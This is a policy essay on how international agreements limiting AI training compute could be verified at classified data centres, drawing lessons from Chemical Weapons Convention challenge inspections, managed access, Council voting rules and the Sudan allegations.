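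The missile talks suggest that governments can stop this loop of reasoning. The negotiators accepted weaker detection in return for less exposure, so each side's demands shrank instead of growing. Daley wants to make such trades easier by having both countries test equipment before they negotiate. The proposal is modeled on a group of scientists that spent two decades developing methods later used to monitor the ban on nuclear tests. A similar group for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

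Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Tools that return only a verdict could keep a model's parameters secret, but they would do less to protect what inspectors learn by being in the building.

### What a visit to a classified AI site would give away

Daley lists several things a monitor could learn while checking the size of a training run, including how fast a state can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. The table adds what inspectors would notice on a visit and how a host might obscure it.

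| What inspectors see or measure | What a rival could infer | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Total capacity, and any chips obtained despite export controls | Very little, because the check depends on the count |
| Power use over time | Spare capacity, and surges during a crisis | Give totals for longer periods |
| Outages and idle racks | How reliable the machines are | Report broken, idle and reserve chips as one figure |
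| Cables between racks | The largest job the site can run, and its weak points | Show only the cables that leave each zone |
| Dates of declared runs | The pace of experiments, and when a new model may be ready | Release the dates after a delay |
| Badges, entrances and escorts | Which agencies use the site | Use a separate entrance and plain badges |
| Substation, cooling plant and generators | Where sabotage or an attack would do most harm | Little, because satellites can see much of this already |

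Spare capacity may be the most useful of these facts to a rival. Suppose a site has 100,000 GB200-class chips and power readings show that 30 percent of them are idle. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the idle chips could perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The rival would then know that the host could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about four days without interrupting other work. A defence ministry would normally classify a comparable figure for its ammunition reserves.

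Most of the protective steps in the table weaken the check. Kimpson used readings to catch secret training within seconds, which would be impossible if the host supplied only monthly totals. Delay also weakens the check. Daley points out that if a system detects a banned run after the host has finished and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. One compromise would be to keep detailed readings under joint seal at the site, release only totals, and open the details if the totals looked wrong.

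Covering a rack hides its contents, but inspectors would still learn that the site exists and how large its electricity supply is. A host that finds those facts too sensitive to share could not use managed access there at all. Most large data centres would lose little secrecy, since a rival with good satellites probably knows roughly this much already. A small site that looks like an office block would lose more.

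### What security officials feared from chemical inspectors

The United States had a similar argument over chemical inspections, and the fullest public account of it is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). Two years earlier, a government working group had warned that challenge inspections at sites unrelated to chemical weapons would be manageable, but "only with great difficulty and security costs". The group considered managed access the key to controlling the risk.

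Much of the alarm came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which analysed several mock inspections. In one experiment, a team collected samples only from outside a rocket propellant plant. The samples were enough for the laboratory to identify classified ingredients, including the oxidisers and the substances that control how fast the propellant burns.

Another test examined what an inspector could learn by looking. At a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990, a company engineer unfamiliar with the plant joined the mock inspectors with orders to spy. The engineer deduced some proprietary details of the production process by walking around and reading records. Officials called the test unrealistic because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, no ordinary inspection duties and less supervision than the rest of the team.

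The government told the committee that careful preparation would protect its secrets. By 1994 the Pentagon's inspection agency had spent nearly 5,000 working days on at least 118 exercises and mock inspections for the Convention. It kept a database of government sites and more than 11,000 defence contractors so it could warn a site quickly and send help. Officials also acknowledged that parts of some American facilities were too secret for any access, and promised to offer other evidence instead.

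The committee was satisfied that officials were taking reasonable steps, but thought some secrets would probably be lost, at least through perimeter monitoring, which the host has less power to restrict. Earlier arms control inspections had apparently led to no serious loss of classified information, which suggests that trained escorts can do much to protect it.

An AI agreement should restrict measurements made outside a data centre as well as inside it. Inspectors at a substation could record power use thousands of times a second, and that detail might reveal much more than whether the machines were busy. Negotiators could limit inspectors to hourly averages unless the host agreed to more detail.

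Any material that leaves the site also becomes more revealing with time. Livermore's results depended on taking samples away and applying every available method to them. A rival that kept power records from a data centre could reanalyse them whenever its software improved. The Convention requires the inspectorate's staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but it exempts the organisation from liability for leaks. The agreements would also give little protection if a foreign intelligence service stole the inspectorate's archive. An AI inspectorate would hold a list of its members' most important military computers, so it should keep as little detail as possible and delete it early.

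The comparison with chemical weapons inspections is least reassuring about the value of what inspectors might take. Someone who learns a propellant's recipe from a sample still has to build a factory to make it, whereas a copied AI model is ready to run.

### The inspectors' own equipment

Chemical inspectors use their instruments on samples, but AI inspectors might attach theirs to the network, like the taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Scher and Thiergart suggest that rivals could jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test a model's abilities. The bot would need direct access to the model's parameters and might have to run repeated experiments and retrain the model.

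A classified network with no outside connection is hard to enter, but an inspector who plugs in a computer creates a connection that attackers would be tempted to use. AI models that help attackers find weaknesses in software increase the danger, because the host can no longer count on attackers lacking the skill or time to exploit that connection. The host could use similar models to search the inspectors' software for flaws, although this would not reveal a malicious circuit inside a chip.

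Equipment therefore needs ranking by what it could do if an enemy controlled it. A power meter outside the hall, with no data connection to the computers, could reveal only electrical readings. A passive splitter cannot send commands back. A tap with a programmable processor is riskier because it handles secret traffic, and so is an evaluations bot, which handles the model itself. A cautious host would allow only the simplest devices in working halls, confine the rest to the sealed audit room, and keep every storage device that had been inside.

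Some proposals would also let a device restrict what chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices built into AI chips that could support commitments between states. It adds that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country. No military would accept foreign-designed hardware that might switch off its forces in a war. Devices that only verify would be easier to accept, although the host could stop the verification at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop verification if the other did.

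### Three ways to separate the work

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous where the limited activity shares a site with other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe make the same point about nuclear power, which states usually keep apart from the rest of their armed forces. An inspector can therefore examine a reactor closely and learn little about tanks or aircraft. Computers are not naturally isolated in this way, but a government could isolate its declared training by choosing where it takes place.

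| | What inspectors could learn | What the host could hide | What inspectors would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate building with its own power and network | The capacity and pace of declared training | Undeclared training elsewhere on the base | Every cable in and out, and any chips in other buildings |
| Partitioned hall | The same, plus the rough size and power use of the secret part | Chips or data links shared across the partition | The wall, the floor, the power feeds and the network |
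| Time-shared cluster | The working schedule of every user, and possibly traces of secret jobs | Undeclared training during the secret hours | Each change of user, and the total hours |

A separate building outside the base's inner fence is the best option for the host. Inspectors could use their own entrance and have full access to the chips without passing an operations room. It is also the most expensive option, since the host needs another substation, cooling plant and guard force. The training data may still be classified, in which case the files would need protection. The finished model also has to reach its users. An agreement could allow one metered link, or require guards to carry the model across on a disk after both sides had recorded its hash.

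A wall through an existing hall costs less, but the two halves normally share electricity, cooling and staff. Under a strict limit on training compute, even small amounts of shared power matter. One megawatt supplies about 600 GB200 processors, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in 19 days but would need more than five years to reach 10^26. Inspectors would want separate power feeds with a meter on each. They would also have to check under the floor for fibres, since a few could join the two halves into a single cluster.

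Large computers are usually time-shared because operators dislike leaving costly chips idle, but time-sharing is the worst option for verification. If 10,000 GB200-class chips did declared work for 90 percent of the year and secret work for the rest, the secret hours would allow about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below a limit of 10^26 but more than thirty times a limit of 10^24. Inspectors would also see when the secret work began and ended, so a sudden change in the timetable could warn a rival that an operation was coming.

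A host could reduce the damage by fixing the secret hours months ahead and keeping to them whether it needed them or not. Between users, it would clear the machines and pass a memory test like the one Cankaya describes. That would protect the files reasonably well, but it would not show what had happened during the secret shift.

Separation works best when a host wants to prove something about a particular run. It is less useful for proving that no other run took place, because the chips in the secret building could have been used for one. Those chips would need cruder limits that reveal less, such as a cap on their number or power supply, or the restricted links between small groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest. As with a closed room, such caps would allow a useful amount of secret computing under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but very little under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

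Some chips will never be in a separate building. Drones and other weapons may carry powerful AI chips, and inspectors could not examine those chips without examining the weapon. Each chip alone is poorly suited to training a large model, so an agreement on training could reasonably leave out chips installed in weapons, as long as it counted the spares.

### Where secret AI computing takes place now

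Armed forces and intelligence agencies already run commercial AI models on classified machines, and much of this computing takes place in purpose-built data centres. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had deployed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, so this use was inference and would not have counted towards a limit on training.

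Newer facilities will be able to do both. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on data centres for American government customers, with construction due to start in 2026. The data centres would add almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top secret, secret and restricted government clouds, and their services would include training and adapting models. Half of that power could run about 390,000 GB200-class chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in three days if they could all work together. The capacity will be spread over several sites, so fewer chips would be available for any one run.

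Nuclear weapons laboratories are a harder case. Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. In January 2025 the laboratory agreed to run one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for scientists at three weapons laboratories, as part of a plan to move the machine to a classified network. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, Venado could reach 10^24 FLOP in 11 or 12 days but would need about three years to reach 10^26. Inspectors who asked what it was used for in a given two weeks would be asking about nuclear weapons research.

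Governments rarely publish the size of training runs on classified machines, and China discloses less about its military computing than the United States does. Outsiders can therefore estimate the computing capacity of some of these sites, but not how that capacity has been used.

The American pattern makes physical separation realistic, because a purpose-built government cloud can stand well away from missile stores and command posts, and inspectors could visit it without seeing either. Inside such a cloud, however, many agencies share the same machines, as in the time-shared cluster. To keep declared training apart from the agencies' other work, a government would have to reserve a building for it and accept that some of the chips there would stand idle between runs. This would be easiest to arrange before the new data centres are finished, because moving power feeds and network cables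 in a working top secret facility would be slow and would expose a good deal to the people doing it.

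## Who can demand an inspection, who judges the result, and why the right has gone unused

A government that set aside a separate building for declared training would still need rules on who could send inspectors there and who would judge their findings. The Convention has had detailed rules on both since 1997, but its members have apparently never carried out a challenge inspection. If an AI agreement copied the system, its inspection rights could go unused too.

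### Making a request and stopping one

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets no quota on inspection requests and no standard of proof. The experts at the 2002 workshop that Tucker summarised thought a state could request an inspection with far less than conclusive evidence and without revealing its sources.

The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. That takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can let the inspection proceed by voting against a halt, abstaining or staying away. Masahiko Asada, a law professor at Kyoto University, calls this a "red light" formula in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur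 and Haru (2006). He thinks it makes approval almost automatic. If the Council later decides that a state abused its right to request an inspection, it can consider making that state pay part of the cost.

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires consensus. Either of the council's two first members, the United States and China, could therefore block a visit to its own data centres, unless an accused member had to stand aside. The Convention's red-light vote would not suit such a small council either, because excluding both parties would leave nobody to stop an abusive request. It needs enough members who are not involved in the dispute.

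The right to demand an inspection also covers places that a member controls abroad. But Asada points out that if the place is in a country outside the Convention, the accused state only has to show that it took all necessary measures to get the inspectors in. An AI agreement with few members would leave many countries outside it, and a member could put a data centre in one of them.

### The inspectors and the observer

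No national of the accusing or accused state may join the inspection team. The Director-General chooses the team from the OPCW's own trained staff and cannot hire outside experts for a particular inspection. If an AI inspectorate followed these rules, it could not send its American or Chinese engineers when one of those countries accused the other, although the leading AI developers are in those two countries. It would have to recruit enough specialists from other countries before the first accusation.

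The accusing state may send an observer, but must name them in its request. The host should normally accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the observer sees only what the host allows but may contact the accusing state's embassy throughout the visit. The observer can make recommendations to the inspectors, who must keep the observer informed of their progress and findings.

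The observer is there mainly to assure the accusing government that the inspectors were thorough. Tucker's workshop also expected the observer to pass intelligence to the inspectors in confidence, so that the accusing government could keep it out of the written request. But the observer works for a foreign government and does not have the inspectors' duty to protect the host's secrets. A host might object that the observer could spy, as the observer in the British exercise had orders to do.

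At a classified data centre, the duty to keep the observer informed could defeat an information barrier. If the inspectors passed on power readings as well as the agreed yes-or-no result, the rival government would have them within minutes. An AI agreement could limit what the observer is told to that result and the progress of the inspection. The Convention allows the observer to come from a third country, and an AI agreement could require it.

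### Reporting the findings

The inspectors have 72 hours after returning to their office to submit a preliminary report, which the Director-General sends to both governments and the Council. The host must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. The host can ask the secretariat not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The secretariat should accept these requests where possible, but it makes the decision. Detailed evidence about the suspected breach goes into an appendix that stays at the OPCW.

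In their report, the inspectors must assess how much access the host gave and how far this let them do their job. A host that kept them out of the important rooms therefore cannot expect them to report only that they found no violation.

These deadlines are long by AI standards. In the 20 days before the draft is due, a site with 100,000 GB200-class chips at 40 percent utilisation could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for a run well above even the looser limit considered earlier. An AI agreement might let inspectors require that the disputed chips be switched off until the Council had read the preliminary report. A pause of a few days would be expensive for an honest host but easier to accept than an indefinite one.

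### Judging an unclear result

The Council reviews the report, but its power to declare a violation is uncertain. According to Asada, the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the Conference declare one, and the final text says only that the Council must "address" concerns about compliance. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, infers from the voting rules that the Council can decide whether a violation has occurred, although some negotiators thought each government should judge for itself.

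The Council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to decide a matter of substance, so 14 members can block a decision. An accused state with powerful allies would find it hard to stop an inspection but much easier to stop a finding against it. If the Council acts, it can ask the state to correct the problem. The Conference can restrict the state's rights or recommend collective measures, and either body can take a grave case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

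Participants in Tucker's workshop expected unclear results, with inspectors finding at most "a whiff of cordite". The inspectors' mandate might be too vague to settle anything, or they and the host might fail to agree on access. The participants thought a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of chemical munitions, because refusing would do less political damage than getting caught.

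Governments would then have to decide what a refusal meant. A refusal is weaker evidence of cheating at more secret sites, because innocent hosts have more to protect there. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a host is cheating. It also thinks that a cheating host would close the decisive room nine times out of ten, and an innocent one three times out of ten. If the host closes the room, the government should raise its estimate to 67 percent. If an innocent host would close the room seven times out of ten at an intelligence agency's data centre, a refusal there should raise the estimate only to 46 percent.

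### A record without a challenge inspection

In 1992 some officials expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year once the treaty took effect, according to Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, in another chapter of the book edited by Thakur and Haru. Asada found that none were made in the first eight years. Trapp, writing in 2019, describes several later cases in which governments chose other methods. As of early December 2026, there was no known report of a challenge inspection.

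The accusations against Sudan are the latest test of the right to demand an inspection. The United States announced in 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it repeated the charge at the Executive Council in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. The US *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), delivered at the Council's March session, asked Sudan to declare any munitions and production sites and to work with the OPCW. The UK's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Sudan to publish the results of its own investigation.

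By July, Sudan had said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). The National (2026) reported that in September the OPCW described the clarification process as ongoing, and that experts were calling for an inquiry, with a challenge inspection as one option. On 23 November Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's Director-General, confirmed that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX. She had also offered Sudan technical help to investigate reports of chemical weapons stocks, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

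Under Article IX, a government that is still dissatisfied can ask the Council for more clarification, and the Council can have experts examine the evidence. If a doubt remains 60 days after the request, the government can ask for a special session of the Conference. Any request already before the Council in early September had passed the 60-day mark by late November. A government can also demand an inspection at any stage.

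If a state requested an inspection of Sudan soon, Sudan would still be on the Council and would presumably receive a copy of the request at once. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan loses its seat in May 2027. The early copy would give Sudan some extra time to prepare, though it could not vote on the inspection.

### Why governments hold back

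The longest-running example is the dispute between the United States and Iran. At the Convention's first review conference in 2003, American officials said they believed that Iran had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. Iran denied this and accused the United States of violating the Convention, partly through its 1998 law. Asada suggests several reasons why the United States did not request an inspection.

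One explanation is the risk to intelligence sources, since a request could show Iran what the United States knew and how it had found out. Tucker's workshop warned that anything a government told the Council would probably leak, and recommended using press reports and other public evidence where possible. This explanation is less convincing for Sudan, because journalists have already published a lot. Sputnik cites a Washington Post investigation, based on videos, documents and text messages, into an alleged secret chlorine stockpile, bomb tests and a list of targets. However, Sudan's delegation has argued that nobody can deal objectively with an allegation without seeing the information behind it (Sudan Tribune (2026)). An accuser that wanted to keep its best evidence secret would face the same demand after requesting an inspection.

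The accuser may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. If a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance of cheating, and inspectors would discover a real violation half the time, a clean visit should lower its estimate to 25 percent. That is still a serious suspicion, but the public may hear that inspectors have cleared the accused. Asada thinks such a result would make it harder for the United States to justify acting alone. A misleading clean result would be more likely for AI, because much of the evidence could disappear before the inspectors arrived.

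A government that requests an inspection also risks retaliation. Iran, for example, could have answered an American request by demanding a visit to a US facility. If the President had then used the national security exception in the 1998 act, the United States would have broken the Convention. But Iran could have demanded an inspection at any time, as could Cuba, which accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base. Fear of retaliation may explain why governments avoid being the first to request an inspection, but it does not explain why countries with complaints against the United States also made no request.

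Governments also have less confrontational options. In 2014, after new reports of toxic chemicals in the Syrian war, the OPCW set up two special teams with Syria's consent. One investigated the reported attacks and the other examined gaps in Syria's declaration. Trapp says governments feared that a challenge inspection would carry too much political risk and that a failed one could damage the system. Consent got inspectors into the country, but OPCW members had not negotiated the teams' terms of reference. The teams therefore depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and critics could more easily attack their methods.

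Syria also provides the best evidence that procedure was not the main obstacle. In 2013 the Council instructed inspectors to visit any additional Syrian site that a member identified as part of the chemical weapons programme, unless consultations settled the matter or the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. The Council could not stop such a visit by vote. Members never used this easier route either, which still required one of them to name a site and take responsibility for the accusation.

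The debate returned in April 2018, when a US-led coalition bombed Syrian targets a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 law journal article, argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Neutral inspectors could then have tested the case for at least some of the targets. But a challenge inspection that used all its permitted time would have taken eight and a half days, including the minimum notice period, which is longer than the week between the attack and the air strikes. Governments that wanted a quick military response would have had to wait for findings that might have been inconclusive.

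Of these explanations, fear of an inconclusive result and the availability of softer alternatives fit the most cases. Both would probably apply to AI too, since a government that suspected a secret training run could tighten chip exports, raise the matter privately or publish satellite images without risking its credibility on an 84-hour inspection.

### Whether an unused right still deters

The right may be valuable even though it has gone unused, because a state planning a violation cannot be sure that nobody will demand an inspection. That state may spend money on concealment or give up the plan. Asada regards deterrence as the system's central function. Violations that are deterred cannot be counted, because they never take place.

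Many developed members, particularly in the European Union, argue that deterrence depends on a real prospect of inspections. Britain wanted inspections to become more routine for this reason. India objected that frequent inspections would invite abuse and compared them to casually entering somebody else's house. Participants in Tucker's workshop agreed with Britain on the principle and thought one or two inspections a year would be good for the Convention. They also warned against demanding an inspection over a trivial matter to test the procedure.

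Britain has the better argument on deterrence, because even perfect inspectors cannot catch a violator unless a state requests an inspection. If a violator puts the chance of a request at 5 percent, its risk of discovery through a challenge inspection is at most 5 percent. After decades without a request, it may put the chance even lower. The right of inspection also did not restrain a government at war in Syria, where chemical weapons use continued after the country joined the Convention in 2013. An unused right probably deters best when a state has other reasons to comply and would be harmed by suspicion, as a large AI power might be.

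### Exercises and money

Most rehearsals of managed access have been national exercises. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial inspections, and OPCW staff had taken part in some. The exercises exposed practical weaknesses. At one commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change. The inspectors could not search them all, so they concentrated on tankers and lorries carrying drums. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not consider exit records credible if the host had compiled them before the inspectors arrived.

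Workshop participants rehearsed an inspection on paper. The host of a fictional research laboratory let inspectors into five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random. Some participants thought the inspectors should have refused this offer, because random choice works best when the rooms look alike and have the same purpose. Several wanted the inspectors to walk past all the rooms with the doors open before choosing five. By this reasoning, random selection suits a hall of identical server racks better than a laboratory, where inspectors can get clues from the equipment in each room.

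Inspectors can also suggest protective measures, so an AI inspectorate could train them to arrive with a list of acceptable covers and measurements instead of waiting for the host to propose them.

The Director-General still reports to the Council on whether the secretariat is ready for a challenge inspection, and the item was on the agenda for the July 2025 session (OPCW, 2025). The workshop noted that the OPCW's budget had no separate line for challenge inspections. In its fictional case, sending 30 inspectors would have meant cutting routine visits to the chemical industry.

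On 23 November 2026 Dallafior told members that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that she planned to pause operational activities in December to take stock, and that the destruction of banned munitions in Syria might have to stop. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has also halted its own funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

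The member that has pressed the Sudan allegations hardest has therefore weakened the organisation that would investigate them. An AI inspectorate would be at least as exposed, because the states with the most data centres would probably be its largest funders. A government that disliked a forthcoming inspection could pay late. Members could reduce this risk by paying into a separate inspection fund before the agreement took effect and topping it up after each visit.

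### Inspections without an accuser

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published in June 2026, argues that states tend not to use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. It recommends continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspections as a backup. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

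Automatic triggers would remove several of the reasons governments have for not requesting inspections. No government would have to reveal a source or invite retaliation, and none would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. Triggers would help less against a state with powerful friends, because the case would still go to the same divided council. Under the Convention, a great power and a few allies can rarely stop an inspection, but they may well be able to prevent a finding afterwards.

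False alarms are a bigger practical difficulty. Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres and checks the data from each once a month. If each check has a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, there will be about 24 false alarms a year. If one site is breaking the agreement and the system catches it, only one alarm in 25 will be genuine. Foreign inspectors would repeatedly visit military sites that had done nothing wrong, and governments would soon want to raise the threshold.

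A better trigger would have two stages. After an alarm, the host would have a few days to explain it and release detailed readings held under joint seal. Inspectors would go in only if the explanation failed. If this step resolved nine in ten false alarms, two or three needless inspections would remain each year, not far above the number that Tucker's workshop considered healthy for chemical weapons. The delay would give a guilty host more time to destroy evidence, so the scheme would depend on records already out of the host's reach.

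Even then, a classified site would have to supply the monitoring data, which are part of what its owner wants to hide, and an undeclared site would supply none. Governments would still argue, but about where to set the threshold and who could change it, and they could have that argument before anyone was under suspicion.

### Routine visits and two-party inspections

Regular visits would make entry routine without raising alarm. Britain proposed something similar for chemical weapons in 1989. Members could have requested "ad hoc" inspections of civil or military sites without alleging a breach. Developing countries rejected the plan because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and would have meant more visits to their factories. In 2000, South Africa suggested a purely technical inspection that would fall between routine and challenge inspections.

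European governments had more success with inspections of military activities. Under a 1986 agreement, a state requesting an inspection had to have doubts about compliance and give its reasons. The 1994 version dropped both requirements, probably because inspections had become routine, according to Asada. Asada hoped for a similar change under the Convention and suggested that a friendly government could make the first request, to settle a technical question. An AI agreement could start with such visits, which would test its covers and meters before a crisis.

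Routine visits would suit declared AI sites, since inspectors could check seals and count chips without implying guilt. A host could prepare the site once and reuse the arrangements. But frequent visits would reveal more about the site's operations, and governments would still need the right to demand challenge inspections of undeclared sites, even if they rarely used it.

The United States and China could also inspect each other directly, as is usual in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that two-party treaties used inspectors from the parties themselves 95 percent of the time. Even in treaties with more members, international organisations supplied the inspectors in only 47.4 percent of cases. The figures show which inspectors governments have accepted, but not which were better at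 finding violations.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Each country had a reason to treat the other's inspectors properly, because its own inspectors were working in the other country. In a similar arrangement for AI, each side could choose inspectors who knew its rival's chips and software, without having to meet international recruitment rules.

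If the United States and China inspected each other, no neutral party would judge the results. If American inspectors reported undeclared AI training at a Chinese military site and China denied it, other governments would have little basis for deciding whom to believe. Each inspector would also work for the government most interested in the host's secrets. The two countries could keep their own inspectors for counting chips and watching meters, and give disputed samples to a panel from third countries. Both might resist giving the panel the access to sealed records it would need, but its verdict would be harder to dismiss as a rival's accusation.

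### Finding inspectors who understand AI

A neutral inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. They also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment drives away experienced people.

Most inspectors at AI facilities would not need to be AI specialists. Electricians and network engineers could check meters and cables, and auditors could compare inventories. A small group of specialists would still have to judge whether a disputed job was training or inference and whether a host had disguised it. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many AI specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, more than half of the OPCW's entire budget of about $91 million.

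Secondments could bring in some of these specialists for a year or two, but companies and governments would worry about people who had recently inspected a competitor's systems. Longer contracts would reduce that problem and let inspectors build experience. Inspectors would also need regular retraining, since AI methods change within months and a specialist five years out of industry might not recognise the newest training methods.
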